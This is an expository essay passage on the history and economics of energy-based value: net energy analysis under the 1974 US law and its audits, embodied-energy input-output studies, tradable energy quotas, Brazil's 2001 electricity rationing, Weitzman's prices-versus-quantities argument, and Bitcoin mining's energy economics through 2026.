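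Energy units attracted other researchers because inflation does not affect them. Bruce Hannon, an engineer at the University of Illinois, proposed energy as a standard of value in 1973, and Martha Gilliland argued in the journal *Science* in 1975 that energy analysis could guide public policy. Hannon and his colleague Robert Herendeen also published a table of the energy that each American industry used, directly and through its suppliers. Slesser (1978) recalls in *Energy Analysis* that they had begun the table years before the embargo, but the oil price rise brought it enormous attention. By early 1974 people were quoting figures for the energy needed to make all sorts of products without any agreed way to calculate them, and some bad figures about nuclear power were circulating. Twenty-four specialists then spent a week in Sweden working out common rules.

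### What Congress required and what the auditors found

Slesser credits Odum with helping to get the net energy requirement through Congress. The requirement, section 5(a)(5) of the Federal Nonnuclear Energy Research and Development Act of 1974 (Public Law 93-577), was one of the principles the act set for the new Energy Research and Development Administration (ERDA). Under it, a technology's potential to produce net energy once it was in commercial use "shall be analyzed and considered in evaluating proposals". The clause set no minimum yield and prescribed no method.

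The General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, checked on progress two and a half years later. Canfield (1977), in *Net Energy Analysis*, its report to ERDA, found that most of the agency was ignoring the idea:

| Part of ERDA | Use of net energy | Explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Fossil energy | Routine in broad planning | Continued only processes with a positive yield, but seldom calculated it for individual proposals |
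| Solar energy | Very little | Doubted the methods behind existing studies |
| Geothermal energy | None | Thought the results unreliable, but was beginning to consider using them |
| Magnetic fusion | None | Had no plant design advanced enough to analyse |
| Conservation research | None | Scored projects on energy savings, cost, risk and other factors |
| Conservation in buildings and industry | None | Planned to add it to a computer model that ranked proposals |

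ERDA's planning office had committed $672,000 over two financial years to outside studies, most of them meant to produce a uniform method, but its guidelines were still incomplete in May 1977. The auditors recommended a formal plan with target dates, but their recommendation seems to have made little difference. GAO's *DOE Funds New Energy Technologies Without Estimating Potential Net Energy Yields* (1982) reported that the Department of Energy, which had absorbed ERDA, was not doing the analysis either and questioned whether it was feasible or useful. The clause remains in *The Public Health and Welfare*, Title 42 of the US Code.

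Officials had some excuse, because the studies disagreed widely. Canfield compared two that used different methods and boundaries. The first found that oil shale returned 25.6 units of energy for each unit used, while the second found a net loss. For solar electricity, the first found a return of 4.2 and the second again found a net loss. Geothermal power had a higher return in the second study, at 57 compared with 7.7 in the first. An official choosing between shale and geothermal power would therefore have reached opposite decisions depending on which study they used.

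### One shale plant, three answers

Much of the disagreement came from the system boundary, which defines the inputs an account includes. Energy analysts told the auditors that setting this boundary was their hardest problem. Some studies counted only the energy needed to extract, process and deliver a fuel. Others added the fuel left in the ground, the energy workers used for commuting, or the energy needed to build new towns for them.

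*The Application of Net Energy Analysis to Synthetic Fuels*, an appendix to a US government study from the mid-1970s, shows how much this can matter. *The Application of Net Energy Analysis to Synthetic Fuels* takes a hypothetical plant, designed by engineers at the oil company ARCO, that makes 100,000 barrels of shale oil a day. The plant is the same in every row:

| What counts as an input | Energy out per unit of energy in |
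|---|---|
| Fuel and electricity from outside the plant | 8.8 |
| The above, plus the shale fuel that the plant burns itself | 2.6 |
| Both of the above, plus the energy in shale that the miners leave behind | 0.75 |

For every 100 units of energy it delivers, the plant takes in about 11 from outside, burns about 27 of its own and leaves about 95 in the ground. The engineers could agree on all these numbers and still disagree about whether the plant produced any net energy.

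Which boundary to use depends on the purpose. The first ratio is useful for finding how much existing fuel the plant will take from other users, and the second for finding how much of the mined shale reaches customers. The third makes sense only if mining ruins the remaining shale and people could otherwise have used it. As the appendix argues, an energy resource is costly only if it has a valuable alternative use. This is a test of opportunity cost, and measuring energy is not enough to apply it. Analysts of AI face a similar choice when they decide whether to count the energy used to make the chips.

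The public argument was much cruder. In June 1974 *Business Week* reported that Texaco had decided not to bid for shale leases in Colorado, and suggested that the oil would barely replace the energy used to produce it. Two weeks later the magazine printed a letter from Texaco saying it had weighed many factors and was still interested in shale. Few newspapers repeated the denial, and many people continued to believe that producing shale oil used more energy than it yielded, although nobody had yet studied the question systematically.

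### Counting the energy in a machine

Even after choosing a boundary, an analyst needs to know how much energy went into the plant's steel, concrete and machinery. Canfield describes three methods:

- **Process analysis** lists the materials, equipment and fuel for each step and estimates the energy behind each item. It is good for direct inputs, but the list has to stop somewhere. The mine needs a truck, the truck needs steel, and the steelworks needs trucks and coal.
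- **Input-output analysis** starts from a table of what each industry buys from every other industry in dollars, and converts the dollars into energy. It follows the chain of suppliers all the way back, but it gives only averages. A dollar of steel from an efficient mill counts the same as one from a wasteful mill.
- **Eco-energetics**, the approach associated with Odum, adds the work of people and nature. If a company turns grassland into a strip mine, the account includes the air and water purification that the grass used to provide.

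ERDA wanted to combine process analysis for direct inputs with input-output analysis for the rest. Reliable data were scarce for all the methods. Analysts struggled to find figures for the energy used to make a mining machine or a power station's concrete, and the figures they found were often old or not broken down by region or site.

The input-output method deals neatly with industries that supply each other. Embodied energy is all the energy used directly and indirectly to produce a good, and the method requires that none of it disappear on the way through an industry:

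energy taken directly from nature + energy embodied in purchases = energy embodied in output

Imagine an economy with two industries. Mining produces 100 units of coal, of which 30 go to make goods. The goods industry produces 50 units, of which 20 go to the mines as tools and machinery. All the energy, 100 units, enters through mining. If *c* is the energy embodied in a unit of coal and *g* the energy embodied in a unit of goods, the two balances are:

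100 + 20g = 100c (mining)

30c = 50g (goods)

The second balance gives g = 0.6c. Substituting this into the first gives 100 + 12c = 100c, so c is 100 ÷ 88, or about 1.14, and g is about 0.68. A unit of coal embodies more than one unit of energy because the miners' tools took energy to make. The industries have 70 units of coal and 30 of goods left over for everyone else. Together these embody 79.5 + 20.5 = 100 units of energy, which equals the amount that came in.

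The mine's net energy follows from the same figures. Its 20 units of tools embody about 13.6 units of energy, and its coal contains 100 units, a return of about seven to one.

In 1882 Engels thought it impossible to compute the energy value of a screw, but by the 1970s analysts could estimate an average. Herendeen and Robert Costanza of Louisiana State University later published results for 1967 in which the category for screws, bolts and similar parts embodied about 37 kilowatt-hours per dollar, at 1972 prices. Technocracy's shops would have needed to know the energy in a particular screw, which cannot be determined from this average.

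### Does economic value follow energy?

If each unit of coal or goods in the example is worth a dollar, a dollar buys 1.14 units of embodied energy as coal but only 0.68 as goods. The two amounts would be equal if value were proportional to embodied energy, so the energy theory of value fails in this economy.

Costanza claimed in 1980 that the theory held for the American economy. Herendeen challenged the claim the following year, then worked with him on the problem. Costanza and Herendeen (1984), in *Embodied Energy and Economic Value in the United States Economy*, divided the economy into 87 sectors, wrote an energy balance for each and solved them for 1963, 1967 and 1972. They counted households and government among these sectors, although most analysts treated both as outside the production system. This made labour a product like any other, with the embodied energy of the food, fuel and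 other things that workers' families consumed.

The measure of fit is R², the share of the variation in one quantity that a straight line through the data accounts for. It runs from 0 to 1. These are the results for embodied energy and the dollar value of each sector's output:

| Year | All 87 sectors | Leaving households and government out of the comparison | As in the previous column, but with energy counted where it enters the economy |
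|---|---|---|---|
| 1963 | 0.981 | 0.858 | 0.239 |
| 1967 | 0.984 | 0.866 | 0.251 |
| 1972 | 0.978 | 0.851 | 0.247 |

The middle column is the fairest test, because households and government are so much bigger than the other sectors that they dominate the fit. For the last column, the calculation assigned all the energy to the five energy industries, such as coal mining and electric utilities. For the other two, it assigned fuel to the sector that burned it. Costanza and Herendeen preferred this second method because energy companies mostly pass fuel on to others. If the five industries are left out, the fit is good under both methods. If they are included and assigned the energy they extract, a dollar of coal in 1967 embodied 40 times as much energy as a dollar of clothing.

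The good fit also depends on including labour. In a test on the 1967 data, including it raised R² for the 85 sectors from 0.394 to 0.866. Critics raised two technical objections.

The economist David Huettner thought the method counted energy twice. A miner's dinner takes energy to produce, and that energy seems to appear once in the food industry and again in the coal that the miner digs. Costanza had replied in 1982, and he and Herendeen considered the objection answered. Their accounts avoid double counting because they no longer treat the dinner as part of the economy's final output, but as an input to labour, as coal is an input to steel. The remaining final output is mostly investment, including investment in people and public services.

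Herendeen himself had raised the other objection, that the result was a mathematical artefact. Wages are typically 30 to 50% of an industry's costs, and if every industry buys a large amount of the same input, their figures for energy per dollar are bound to move closer together. Suppose that in the two-industry economy the mines pay $40 in wages and the goods industry $15, and the workers spend this $55 on $35 of coal and $20 of goods. With a third balance for labour, coal embodies 2.28 units of energy per dollar and goods 2.02. The gap has fallen from 67% to 13%, although neither industry has changed its production methods.

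Costanza and Herendeen answered by repeating the 1967 calculation with invented wage patterns:

| Assumed pattern of labour costs | R² |
|---|---|
| No labour | 0.394 |
| Actual labour costs | 0.866 |
| The same share of each sector's value added (the value of its output minus its purchases from other sectors) | 0.832 |
| The same share of each sector's total inputs | 0.457 |
| "Mirror image", with high and low labour costs swapped | 0.013 |

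Of the four patterns with labour, the uniform share barely improved the fit, and the mirror image removed the correlation almost completely. This is a good answer to the general objection that any large common input would produce a good fit. In a smaller four-sector example, adding labour narrowed the gaps every time energy entered through a single industry, as in the coal example above, but not always when it entered through several.

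Their own analysis also suggests a less exciting explanation for the correlation. Property income, mainly profits, interest and rent, is what remains after a sector has paid its suppliers, workers and taxes. Herendeen had proved in 1981 that every dollar of output embodies the same energy if, and only if, each sector's direct energy intake is proportional to its property income. In the two-industry economy, mining has $40 of property income and goods has $5. If the 100 units of energy had entered in that proportion, about 89 through mining and 11 through goods, every dollar of coal, goods or labour would have embodied 2.22 units.

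In the American data, sectors that burned more fuel tended to have more property income, perhaps because both go with heavy machinery. Replacing labour costs with their mirror image changes the remainder and so breaks the link. The correlation was therefore real in the American economy of those years, but it is as much about wages and profits as about energy, and it does not show that energy causes value.

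### Why the correlation cannot set prices

Energy per dollar can differ widely between sectors even when a regression across whole sectors has a high R². Suppose three industries sell $1 million, $10 million and $100 million of output, which embodies 3, 10 and 120 units of energy. R² is 0.999 because the larger industries have much more of both. Yet a dollar of output from the smallest industry embodies three times as much energy as a dollar from the middle one.

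The real sectors differed by more than that. In 1967 a dollar of real estate embodied about 9 kilowatt-hours and a dollar of chemicals about 102. A government that set prices by embodied energy would have had to raise the price of chemicals elevenfold relative to rents. Differences between individual goods must have been larger still, since each sector is an average of thousands of products. Costanza and Herendeen claimed only a relationship between large aggregates, like the laws that describe a gas but not its individual molecules. They said it need not hold for individual transactions.

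The figures also depend on the prices they would replace. An input-output table records purchases in dollars, so if the price of copper doubles and factories buy the same amount, the table will attribute more energy to copper's users until someone corrects it. The results are averages for a past year, and Slesser points out that they do not give the energy needed to produce one more unit, which a planner would want to know when deciding whether to expand an industry.

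Counting a family's dinner as an energy input to labour makes sense for tracing where energy went. It is an odd basis for deciding what to produce, because most people think mines exist so that families can eat and keep warm. Costanza and Herendeen accepted that whether to include people in the production system depends on what the analysis is for, and that the choice remained debatable for projections.

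### The economists' critique and its limit

Most energy analysts did not want to set prices. Slesser insisted that energy analysis was not a theory of value and should supplement economics. Many economists were unconvinced. Ernst Berndt's *From technocracy to net energy analysis* (1982) placed the new field in an older tradition, and its subtitle refers to "recurring energy theories of value".

Their main complaint, which Mises had made about labour hours, was that a single unit leaves out other scarce resources. The economist Tjalling Koopmans, who had helped to develop linear programming in the West, gave land, water and copper as examples. Slesser replied that energy is special because it has no substitute and cannot be recycled. This is true of energy as a whole, but the value of one more unit still depends on what else is scarce, as Kantorovich's shadow prices show.

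Berndt made a similar point about efficiency in 1978. A typical oil furnace delivered about 60% of its fuel's heat to the rooms of a house. Its efficiency was only 8% when measured against the work the fuel could have done, while an engine-driven heat pump could reach 20% by the same measure. Engineers could see from these figures that a much better heater was possible, but a homeowner could not use them to decide whether to buy one. Suppose spending $1,000 on the furnace saves 20 units of fuel a year, and spending it on a factory machine that is already 30% efficient saves 50. The machine is the better investment even for someone who cares only about saving fuel.

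A net energy ratio can mislead. A pumped-storage station pumps water uphill at night and releases it through turbines when demand peaks. It always loses energy, but it is valuable because electricity is worth more at the peak. Imported oil, by contrast, has an excellent ratio because the importing country spends hardly any energy to get it, but this did not help Americans during the oil embargo.

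None of this makes net energy useless. Pumped storage moves energy to a better time, and a country needs some other source to fill the reservoir. If a source that is supposed to supply the rest of the economy uses more energy than it delivers, no price can make it do that job. The ratio is most important when it is low:

| Energy out per unit of energy in | Gross output needed to deliver 100 units of net energy |
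|---|---|
| 50 | 102 |
| 10 | 111 |
| 2 | 200 |
| 1.1 | 1,100 |

If two studies put a source's energy ratio at 50 and 10, their disagreement matters little to users, but a disagreement between 2 and 1.1 may decide whether the source is worth developing. Supporters of net energy analysis told the auditors that a ratio close to one, or falling, could serve as a warning. They cited an analysis in which the net energy yield of American crude oil had fallen to a tenth of its original level over 40 years, while the price had stayed fairly steady.

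Net energy analysis can also expose a misleading price. The US government held down the price of natural gas in the 1970s, and *The Application of Net Energy Analysis to Synthetic Fuels* describes how a company could then profit by pumping cheap gas into an oilfield to recover oil that contained less energy than the gas. A net energy analysis would show the energy loss at once, but a cost-benefit analysis would show it only if the economist noticed that the official price was too low and replaced it with a shadow price. In this case, the shadow price could be estimated from what buyers paid for the same amount of energy in other fuels.

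## Tradable energy quotas and electricity rationing, 1990s to 2010s

A government can ration fuel and electricity where people buy them and leave other goods to ordinary prices. A shoe factory then needs part of the ration to run its machines, and the price of its shoes reflects what it pays for that part. In the 1990s the English writer David Fleming designed a permanent scheme of this kind for Britain. Brazil rationed electricity on similar lines for nine months from June 2001.

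Under such schemes the authorities fix a physical total, and buying and selling determines who uses it. Unlike Technocracy's energy certificate, the ration does not replace money. A driver still pays pounds for petrol and also gives up units.

### Fleming's quotas

Fleming proposed tradable energy quotas in 1996, according to the University of Bristol's *Tradable Energy Quotas*. A tradable quota is a fixed entitlement to use a resource that its holder may sell. The main steps appear in a short guide from the Organic Research Centre (2020) and in Resilience's *Tradable Energy Quotas*:

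1. An independent Energy Policy Committee sets a national budget for the next 20 years, which shrinks every week. It follows either the country's carbon budget or the amount of fuel available, whichever is tighter.
2. Each week every adult receives an equal number of units free.
3. Companies, public bodies and the government itself buy their units at a weekly auction, which also sets the price for all other trades.
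4. Anyone who buys fuel or electricity pays for it in money and surrenders units as well.
5. Retailers pass the units up the supply chain to energy producers, who hand them to a registrar.
6. People who use less than their share sell what is left, and people who need more buy it.

Suppose each adult receives 80 units a week and a unit costs 10p. A cyclist in a small flat who uses 50 units can sell the other 30 for £3. A commuter who uses 120 has to buy 40 for £4, on top of the petrol bill. Their trades don't change the national total.

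There are far fewer energy producers than households, so officials could enforce the total by checking the producers' units, much as the War Production Board checked tickets at the steel mills. But if producers must account for every unit, the government could use a simpler scheme, called cap and dividend, in which it sells permits only to producers and shares the proceeds equally among all adults. Dark Optimism's *TEQs (downstream) or Cap and Dividend (upstream)?* (2008), by a colleague of Fleming's, argues that when energy supply shrinks, a country without a ration ends up with "rationing by price", and the poor have to do without.

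That is a good objection to simply letting prices rise, but a weak one to cap and dividend. In the example, each adult would receive £8 a week and pay 10p more for each unit's worth of fuel, so the cyclist would still come out £3 ahead and the commuter £4 behind. The best remaining argument for personal quotas is that people may change their habits more when they can see their own account than when they only notice a higher price.

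### Why Britain shelved personal carbon trading

The British government tried to quantify that effect. In 2006 David Miliband, the environment secretary, had taken up a related idea called personal carbon trading. As the UK Energy Research Centre describes it, each person would receive an annual allowance for emissions from household energy, private transport and flights, and could buy or sell allowances. The scheme would not cover emissions from making the goods people bought.

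Miliband's department, Defra, commissioned a set of studies. BIEE's *Personal Carbon Trading* (2008), which presents the economic results, cites an estimate by the consultancy Accenture that the scheme would cost £700 million to £2 billion to set up and £1 billion to £2 billion a year to run. The running costs alone come to roughly £20 to £40 a year for each British adult. People would also spend perhaps four hours each managing their accounts.

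The analysts put the benefit of "visibility" at between nothing and £343 million in 2013. They took Britain's emissions target as given. The country could meet it by cutting emissions at home or by buying international credits, which pay for cuts abroad. If people cut more because they could see their allowance, Britain would need fewer credits, and the money saved was the benefit. The top of the range was about a third of the lowest estimate of running costs, even though the analysts had assumed that the extra cuts would cost nothing on average.

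The public was not enthusiastic either. Two research firms, Opinion Leader and Enviros, had studied opinion for Defra's *Personal Carbon Trading* (2008). According to the news site edie, many of the people questioned opposed the idea because they expected it to be inconvenient and complicated and doubted it would have much effect. But opinion depended on the details, and later survey work suggested that the best designs could win majority support.

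In May 2008 Defra stopped its research into personal carbon trading. According to TABLE's *Personal carbon trading report published by Defra*, the department had found no insurmountable technical obstacles but concluded that the idea was "currently ahead of its time", both in public acceptability and in the technology needed to bring down costs.

The Environmental Audit Committee, a committee of MPs, disagreed within weeks. In its *Select Committee on Environmental Audit Fifth Report*, it accepted that high costs and public resistance were real problems, but regretted the decision and called for more work to start urgently because personal carbon trading "could be essential" to cutting emissions. A year earlier the RSA, a British charity running its own project on the subject, had argued that the government should weigh the costs against wider social benefits. It also suggested that intermediaries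 could manage accounts for people who did not want to do it themselves, which would partly answer the complaint about inconvenience.

The defenders were right that the calculation gave no value to sharing a shortage fairly, which was half the purpose of Fleming's scheme. But a government could achieve the same fairness through cap and dividend without tens of millions of carbon accounts, so Defra's decision was reasonable on the evidence it had. The weakest part of that evidence was the estimate of how people would behave, since nobody in Britain had lived under such a quota.

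### Brazil rations electricity

Hydropower supplied more than 90% of Brazil's electricity (Maurer, *Brazil 2002*, 2012). After several dry years and delays in building other power stations, the country's reservoirs were at about 30% of capacity when electricity rationing began. The rationing affected more than 130 million of Brazil's 170 million people, according to *Critics assail Brazil's electric power rationing plan* (Oil & Gas Journal, 2001).

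ESMAP's *Implementing Power Rationing in a Sensible Way* (2005), from a World Bank energy programme, gives the fullest account. Two of its three authors had advised the Brazilian government during the crisis, so some of its praise for the scheme warrants caution.

Brazil was short of energy rather than power. Its turbines could meet the evening peak, but generating a kilowatt-hour at any time of day used up water that the country would need later. A monthly limit in kilowatt-hours therefore suited the problem well.

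The electricity distributors wanted rolling blackouts instead. They argued that quotas could not cut consumption by 20 to 25% and that customers would not respond to prices. But people who lose power for a few hours can heat their water when it comes back, so a blackout saves less electricity than they would have used during it. One distributor in São Paulo state calculated that it would have to cut customers off for more than 16 hours a day to reach the target.

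President Fernando Henrique Cardoso put his chief of staff, Pedro Parente, in charge, with authority over the energy agencies. Parente chose quotas and announced them two weeks before they took effect. These were the main rules at the start:

| Customer | Monthly quota (share of use a year earlier) | If over the quota | If under the quota |
|---|---|---|---|
| Households using up to 100 kWh a month | 100% | No penalty | Bonus of twice the tariff for each kWh saved |
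| Households using more | 80% | Surcharge of 50% on use from 200 to 500 kWh and 200% above that; power cut off for several days after a second breach | Bonus if surcharges had raised enough money |
| Shops and small industry | 80% | Wholesale price for the excess; power cut off for a day for each 3% over | Bonus if surcharges had raised enough money |
| Large industry | About 70 to 90%, depending on the activity | Wholesale price for the excess | Could sell the unused quota |
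| Farms | 90% | Power cut off for a day for each 6% over | – |
| Government offices | 65% | Power cut off for several days after a second breach | – |

The bonus was generous to poor households. A family that used 90 kilowatt-hours a month at a tariff of R$0.20 would have paid R$18. If it cut its use to 70, its electricity would have cost R$14, and it would have received a bonus of R$8 for the 20 it saved. It would then have paid R$6, a third of its old bill, for about three-quarters of the electricity.

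Poor households saved far more electricity than officials had expected. The government paid out R$833 million in bonuses but collected only R$432 million in surcharges, so the treasury had to cover the difference.

Large users could trade their quotas. ESMAP suggests that an aluminium plant might prefer to shut down if electricity cost more than US$50 a megawatt-hour, whereas a hotel might run a diesel generator costing over US$300 a megawatt-hour. If the hotel buys a megawatt-hour of quota from the plant for US$150, both gain and the country uses no more electricity. In the official auctions, the price of quota fell from R$595 a megawatt-hour on the first day to around R$100 by mid-October, probably in part because firms found cheaper ways to save electricity than they had expected.

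It is hard to tell how much trading helped. Brazil's finance ministry had forecast that the electricity cut would reduce economic growth by two percentage points if officials alone allocated it, but by only 0.8 points with ideal trading. The official auctions handled about 0.02% of the electricity used in the rationed area. Firms traded more outside the auctions, including 184,000 megawatt-hours on one utility's website, but nobody kept complete figures. The recorded trades look much too small to have produced the forecast gain.

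### What it saved and what it cost

From June to December 2001 the rationed regions used about 20% less electricity than a year earlier, and the government never resorted to blackouts. Households cut their use by more than a quarter at the peak. They switched off lamps and freezers, fitted efficient bulbs and took shorter showers.

ESMAP treats the response of the poorest households as proof that the price incentives worked, because these households faced no threat of disconnection. The bonuses very likely helped, but these households also saw a huge publicity campaign and feared blackouts, and customers in the south of the country saved electricity without quotas. The national figures don't show how much the bonuses, the publicity and the fear of blackouts each contributed.

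Savings held up better in some regions than in others. In the north-east they fell from 24% in early July to 10% in early October, while the reservoirs there kept dropping. The government added public holidays to close businesses for long weekends until the rains came.

Rationing also cost distributors and generators so much revenue that the government arranged a rescue, which customers paid for through higher tariffs. Households paid 2.9% more and other customers 7.9% more, for about six years on average. Economic growth slowed sharply in 2001, but Argentina's financial crisis and the attacks of 11 September make it difficult to say how much of the slowdown rationing caused.

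The quotas ended in February 2002, but much of the saving continued. Costa and Gerard (2021), in *Hysteresis and the Welfare Effect of Corrective Policies*, estimate that the programme reduced residential electricity use by 23% and that half of this reduction lasted at least 12 years. ESMAP cites a survey in which 65% of customers said they had kept up their savings after rationing. The share of customers who paid attention to the energy label when buying an appliance rose from 8% before the crisis to 58% afterwards.

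### Meters, old bills and an emergency

Brazil did this without the expensive new accounts that Accenture had priced for Britain, because every customer on the system already had a meter and a monthly bill. The time of use did not matter, so the distributors needed no new meters and only minor changes to their billing.

Each household's quota was also based on its old bills, from mid-2000, so nobody had to decide how much electricity a family of five deserved. This was quick but rough, because a household that had already been careful had less waste to cut, and a family with a new baby needed more than its old bills showed. By late October the São Paulo distributor Eletropaulo, which had 4.7 million customers, had received about 667,000 requests to change a quota and granted 84% of them. The distributors had predicted that these requests would overwhelm them, but they coped.

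Basing quotas on past use would work badly in a permanent scheme. People who expected next year's quota to depend on this year's use would have a reason to use more electricity. New customers have no record of past use, so officials would have to set their quotas some other way.

Brazilians also had good reason to accept the quotas. Newspapers and television showed the reservoirs emptying, and people could expect the restrictions to end when the rains returned. Fleming's budget, by contrast, would have tightened every week for 20 years. Brazilians kept using less electricity after the quotas ended, which shows that they could live comfortably on less, but they might not have tolerated quotas for another decade.

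### When a limit works better than a price

Brazil could have raised the price of electricity until people used 20% less. Fleming's followers also reject using prices to cut carbon emissions. Energy Daily's *Tradable Energy Quotas offer fair and effective route to low carbon society* (2015) reports their argument that a fixed, shrinking cap would be fairer and more effective than carbon taxes and prices. In *Prices vs. Quantities* (1974), the economist Martin Weitzman showed that neither a cap nor a price is always better.

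If officials knew everyone's costs, they could get the right quantity equally well by setting a price or by ordering the quantity directly. In practice they have to guess. If they guess wrong, a set price leads people to save too much or too little, while a set quantity gives officials the total they wanted but may cost far more or less than they expected.

Suppose officials want people to save electricity. They expect the 20th unit of saving to cost $100, with each further unit costing $5 more than the one before. They know their estimate is equally likely to be $20 too high or $20 too low. They can require 20 units of saving or pay $100 for each unit saved. With the payment, people will save only 16 units if each unit costs $20 more than expected, and 24 if each costs $20 less.

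Whether this matters depends on how quickly the benefit of saving another unit changes. In both cases below, the 20th unit is assumed to be worth $100. The losses are averages, measured against what officials would have chosen if they had known the true costs.

| Situation | Value of 16th unit saved | Value of 24th unit saved | Loss with a fixed 20 units | Loss with a $100 price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
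| Reservoir nearly empty | $180 | $20 | $8 | $128 |
| Reservoir fairly full | $104 | $96 | $33 | $1 |

When the reservoir is nearly empty, falling four units short is very costly, so the fixed quantity is much better. When it is fairly full, a few units either way hardly matter, and it is more important to avoid forcing people to make expensive savings. Weitzman's formula gives the same result:

advantage of a price = σ² × (C − B) ÷ 2C²

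σ² is the variance of the error in the cost estimate (20², or 400), C is how much the cost rises with each further unit (5), and B is how much the benefit falls (20 in the first case and 1 in the second). The advantage of a price over a quantity limit is −$120 in the first case and +$32 in the second, which matches the table after rounding. A quantity limit is better whenever B is larger than C.

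Weitzman's own example is a rescue operation that needs a certain number of aircraft. Offering a price for flights would attract the cheapest planes, but disastrously few might come. Brazil faced a similar risk with its reservoirs in 2001. Carbon dioxide is different because one year's emissions add only a little to what is already in the atmosphere, so the benefit of cutting another tonne changes slowly. This favours a tax over a rigid annual cap, although letting people save permits for later years can make a cap the better choice. Weitzman's test therefore supports Fleming's scheme more strongly as a response to a sudden fuel shortage than as a climate policy. The same test applies to any cap, including limits on training computation, which make most sense if harm rises steeply above a certain amount of computation.

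Prices have another advantage when there are many users: those who can save cheaply will save more. Trading gives a cap much of the same benefit, as with the smelter and the hotel, but it works well only if one user's saving can replace another's. *Prices vs. Quantities vs. Tradable Quantities* shows that fixed quantities can be more efficient than tradable ones when the goods are not perfect substitutes. Electricity at night, for example, is not a perfect substitute for electricity at the evening peak.

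Officials can also combine a quantity with a price. Weitzman mentions a two-tier price as one possibility, and Brazil's largest electricity users faced something similar. They paid the normal tariff for electricity within their quota and the wholesale price, which reached R$684 a megawatt-hour, for anything above it.

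## Bitcoin and proposals for energy or compute as money, 2009 to 2026

Fleming's quotas and Brazil's emergency rationing limited how much energy people could use without changing their money. Bitcoin, a digital currency that started in 2009, does not limit energy use, but issuing it consumes a great deal of electricity. Its supporters often call it an energy currency. Henry Ford's dollar might have been a claim on energy, but a bitcoin is not, because nobody has promised to supply electricity in exchange for it. A holder who wants to heat a house has to sell the coin and use the proceeds to pay the electricity bill.

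### How miners get their coins

Bitcoin has no central bank. Computers around the world keep copies of one list of payments, and people called miners compete to add a new batch to it about every ten minutes. Their machines make trillions of guesses a second at a number that will pass a mathematical test. Whoever finds one first adds the batch and collects new coins, plus fees from the people making the payments. The guessing makes the list hard to forge, because a cheat would have to redo the work faster than the honest miners can add to it.

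Bitcoin's software fixes the number of new coins. The reward began at 50 coins a batch and halves about every four years. Since April 2024 it has been 3.125 coins, or about 450 a day at 144 batches a day. About every two weeks, the software makes the test harder if miners have added machines and are finding answers too quickly, or easier if they have switched machines off. After it adjusts, twice as much electricity still produces about 450 coins a day.

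A reader's comment on the Institute of Economic Affairs' *Should currency be denominated in kilowatt hours?* calls Bitcoin "a kilowatthour standard", because cheap electricity makes coins cheaper to create, much as a new seam makes gold cheaper. An important difference is that a new seam also increases the supply of gold. When electricity is cheap, miners make more guesses, but the test gets harder in response, so the supply of coins does not increase in the same way.

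### Why the price drives the electricity use

Miners cannot go on spending more than their rewards are worth. On 5 and 6 December 2026, after a steep fall, Bitcoin traded at between about $41,000 and $45,000. At $45,000, the new coins are worth:

450 × $45,000 = $20.25 million a day

If miners spent all of that on electricity at 5 cents per kilowatt-hour, they could buy 405 million kilowatt-hours a day. That averages about 17 gigawatts, or 148 terawatt-hours a year, roughly 30% of what the International Energy Agency estimates all data centres used in 2025. This is a rough ceiling on actual use, because miners also have to pay for machines, buildings and staff, though fees raise it slightly. If the price doubled to $90,000, the ceiling would double, but the number of new coins would stay the same.

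Miners can exceed the ceiling for a time if they expect the price to recover or have already committed to buying power. *Bitcoin (BTC) Price Prediction* (Ishtiaque, 2026) reported an estimate in late November that mining cost $62,000 a coin and that the electricity cost more than the coin's market price. Miners facing such losses have to use their savings, borrow or switch off.

Which miners switch off first depends mainly on their machines and their electricity price. *Bitcoin Miners Face Record Pressure With Hashprice Below $20* (Belov, 2026) compared two models at the record low earnings of 6 December. The last row below is calculated from those figures and a bitcoin price of $45,000.

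| | Newer machine (S21 XP) | Older machine (S19K Pro) |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity used per day | 87.5 kWh | 66.2 kWh |
| Earnings per day | $5.14 | $2.28 |
| Electricity bill at 5 cents per kWh | $4.37 | $3.31 |
| Left for all other costs | $0.77 | −$1.03 |
| Electricity used per coin earned | 770,000 kWh | 1,300,000 kWh |

The older machine uses about 70% more electricity to earn a coin, but the coin sells for the same price. The average electricity used per coin across all miners follows the price, so it does not support the view that energy gives Bitcoin its value either. When mining becomes unprofitable, owners unplug old machines, the software makes the test easier, and the remaining miners need less electricity for each coin. ChinaTechNews's *Bitcoin mining capitulation* (2026) reports that by late July the test was 19.9% easier than at its peak in November 2025, as returns fell and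 companies redirected their power to AI data centres. One of them, Hut 8, had signed AI contracts worth $26.6 billion. By mining, these companies gave up the rent an AI company would pay for the same grid connection.

The price has also moved in the opposite direction from the energy needed to mine a coin. The test became harder at the end of November 2026, so each coin took more electricity to mine, and the price then fell further. By 5 December Bitcoin was worth about half as much as on 4 November, according to Inquisitr's *Bitcoin falls below $41,000 in steepest weekly drop since at least 2022* (2026). At 5 cents per kilowatt-hour, a coin would have bought about 1.6 million kilowatt-hours on 4 November and 0.8 million on 5 December. The immediate cause seems to have been a warning from the US National Security Agency about AI and encryption, which made investors fear that thieves might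 one day break into Bitcoin wallets.

### Musk and money that nobody can print

Elon Musk, who runs Tesla and SpaceX, is the best-known advocate of the energy argument. In October 2025 an X user wrote that governments were printing money to pay for an AI arms race but could not print energy. Musk agreed and said this was why Bitcoin is based on energy. He said governments had always issued fake money but "it is impossible to fake energy", according to Benzinga's *Elon Musk Says Bitcoin Has Energy*. Later that year he told the podcast host Nikhil Kamath that "energy is the true currency" and that nobody can legislate energy, according to Bitcoin Magazine's *Elon Musk Calls Bitcoin a 'Fundamental' And 'Physics-Based Currency'*.

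A central bank can create a trillion dollars in an afternoon, whereas building power stations takes years, and a Bitcoin miner cannot fake the guesses that mining requires. But Bitcoin is scarce because a software rule limits the total to 21 million coins. The electricity used in mining protects the record of who owns the coins, but it does not make people want them. Anyone could copy the software, rename it and use just as much electricity to issue a second set of coins, which would be as hard to fake as bitcoins but would still be worthless if nobody wanted them.

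Musk may have meant something broader, since he suggested on the same podcast that AI and robots could eventually make money obsolete. In such a world, energy might be the main limit on what people could have, but that alone would not make it money. Steel was one of the main limits on American munitions in 1943, and contractors still paid for it in dollars. Robots would also need copper, land and chips, so pricing their products in energy would ignore the scarcity of those inputs, as Technocracy's energy prices did.

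In an article on the Institute of Economic Affairs' website, the economist Ian Senior proposed a currency that really would be based on energy. Its notes, called Roines, would entitle the holder to a defined number of kilowatt-hours. New power plants would bring more Roines into circulation, and governments could no longer print money at will. Fuel bills would be stable, but only because the currency would itself be a claim on energy. As with Ford's energy dollar, cheaper electricity would reduce what people's savings could buy.

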